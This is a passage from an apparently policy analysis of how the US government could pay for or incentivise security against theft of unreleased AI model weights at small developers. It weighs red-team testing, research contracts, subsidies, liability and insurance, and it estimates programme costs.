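CISA is in a poor position to take on new clients. It has lost nearly 1,000 employees, about a third of its workforce, since President Trump took office, though its acting director planned to hire 300 (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). In September it ended six kinds of free assessment for operators of critical infrastructure because of concerns about workload (Geller, 2026, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*). It has since begun a year-long review of its services (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service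 review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). The president's proposed 2027 budget would cut another $700 million and could lead to 900 more layoffs (Clark and Mannix, 2026, *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*).

The main US law on sharing information about cyber threats is also due to expire on 11 December, after a short extension (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). If it expires, companies would lose legal protections for warning the government or each other about an attack.

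AI developers would therefore need a programme with its own staff. Otherwise, they would compete with power stations and hospitals for the same experts. Red-team tests would be a good place to start. In the low estimate for SL3, a test takes four people six weeks and costs about $250,000. Testing 50 developers once a year would occupy 23 government specialists full time. At the Department of Defense's rate for senior staff, those specialists would cost $5.6 million a year, compared with $12.5 million for outside testers.

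IFP wants the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command to run much tougher tests every quarter, using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials. No commercial tester could fully imitate a state this way. But the proposal covers strategically important AI systems, so few small developers would get priority.

Intelligence agencies could also warn developers when a state targets them. The Cipher Brief opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* suggests classified briefings, a lead agency for the industry and a centre where companies share threat information. It also recommends services modelled on the energy department's programme for electricity companies. Small developers would need unclassified versions of the warnings, since few employ anyone with a security clearance.

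### Research and purchase contracts

Public research has an advantage over grants because every developer can use the results. IAPS recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, hire two programme managers, one for the security of AI hardware and the other for its supply chain. It also suggests prizes and small-business research grants. These could pay for some of what no startup can buy today, such as chips that don't leak secrets through their power use.

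DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge is an encouraging example. This two-year competition offered $29.5 million in prizes for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final round in August 2025, the systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. The finalists agreed to open-source their systems. The results were easy to judge because the organisers had planted the flaws and could count how many were found. Research on chips would take longer and be harder to judge, and it would not help a model that needs protection this year.

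A government can also pay for security through the price of what it buys. The Pentagon does this to some extent with CMMC, because contractors can try to recover their costs in their prices. But they have to pay for much of the security before they win a contract. A government buying AI could avoid this problem by paying in advance. At the low estimate, SL3 would take 28 percent of a contract worth $10 million a year for three years.

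This approach suits a startup that already sells to the government well, but it protects the models that agencies want to use, which aren't necessarily the ones that would do the most harm if stolen.

### Would the money be wasted?

Some of the money would go to developers that would have paid for security anyway. If a programme covered 50 developers and 20 of them would have bought SL3 without help, the cost per additional developer protected would be two-thirds higher than the cost per developer covered. Excluding developers with budgets above, for example, $190 million a year would remove the clearest cases. Such cases are harder to identify among smaller companies, which have an incentive to say they can't afford it.

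A subsidy for prevention is less likely to make a developer careless about theft than to be wasted on products that look good in an application and do little. The developer would still lose the $10 million if its weights were stolen, but people tend to look after their own money better than the government's. The government could hold back part of each payment until the developer passes a red-team test. It should also require a contribution based on what the developer can afford, since a fixed percentage caused trouble in the state and local programme.

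Many models, including published ones and light adaptations of them, don't need this protection. A programme should therefore fund SL3 only for unreleased weights that tests show to be dangerous. The government would have to run those tests itself, because a developer that stood to gain $2 million a year might exaggerate its model's danger.

The most troubling objection to a subsidy is that it makes owning a dangerous model cheaper, so more companies may build one. Each new owner gives thieves another target. Testing can't prevent this, because a model can only be tested after it has been trained. The government could limit support to models whose benefits justify keeping them, and offer other developers help with deleting their weights or storing them offline. Deletion or offline storage would cost far less than a year of SL3 security, but a startup whose business depended on the model would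 probably refuse both.

### Liability and insurance

Instead of paying developers to prevent thefts, the government could make them liable for the damage. A developer that had to pay the full $500 million would have as much reason to invest in security as society does, and taxpayers would pay nothing.

Small companies can't pay such large claims. A startup with $30 million in total can't lose more than that, so on the curve used earlier, it would spend about $1.2 million a year on security. This is more than the $500,000 it would choose without liability, but far below the $6.6 million that would be best for society. Victims might also be unable to prove that a particular attack relied on stolen weights, especially if a state had taken them in secret.

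Compulsory insurance could cover losses that a startup couldn't pay. US officials hoped that insurers would improve security by charging careful customers less, according to *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (2017). The incentive could be strong. Suppose SL3 cuts the annual chance of a $500 million theft from 2 percent to 0.3 percent. A premium that just covered the expected claims would fall from $10 million to $1.5 million. After paying $2.8 million for SL3, the developer would still save $5.7 million a year.

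But an insurer would have no record of past losses to calculate such a premium from. Insurers also avoid covering the worst state attacks. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required cyber policies sold in its market to exclude some losses from state-backed attacks. Insurance may therefore work for thefts by criminals before it works for thefts by states. Even then, SL3 security and the insurance premium would together cost $4.3 million a year, or 14 percent of a $30 million budget, so many startups would still need help or have to give up the model.

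### What it would cost for 50 developers

A programme's cost depends mostly on how many developers need SL3. The next table assumes that each developer receiving SL3 contributes $740,000 a year, the most it would rationally spend on its own in the earlier example, and that the government pays the rest.

| Programme for 50 developers | Public cost per year, low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
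| SL3 for all 50 | $104 million | $402 million |
| SL3 for 10, the $250,000 list for the other 40 | $31 million | $90 million |

The figure of ten in the second, targeted version is a guess at how many small developers have unreleased models that would be dangerous if stolen. Among the other 40, those that publish their weights could spend the money on signing keys and pipeline controls instead.

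At the low estimate, the targeted programme would cost about a tenth of the $300 million that state and local associations requested for one year. It would need about $50 million in the first year, because much of the cost of SL3 comes at the start, and about $22 million in each of the next two. These sums exclude the cost of running the programme and testing the models.

The SL3 part can be justified without assuming a 20 percent chance of theft. On the same curve, SL3 prevents about 85 percent of thefts. If each theft would cost society $500 million, protecting the ten developers is worth the full $28 million a year as long as each would otherwise face at least a 0.7 percent chance of theft each year, or about one theft every 15 years across the group.
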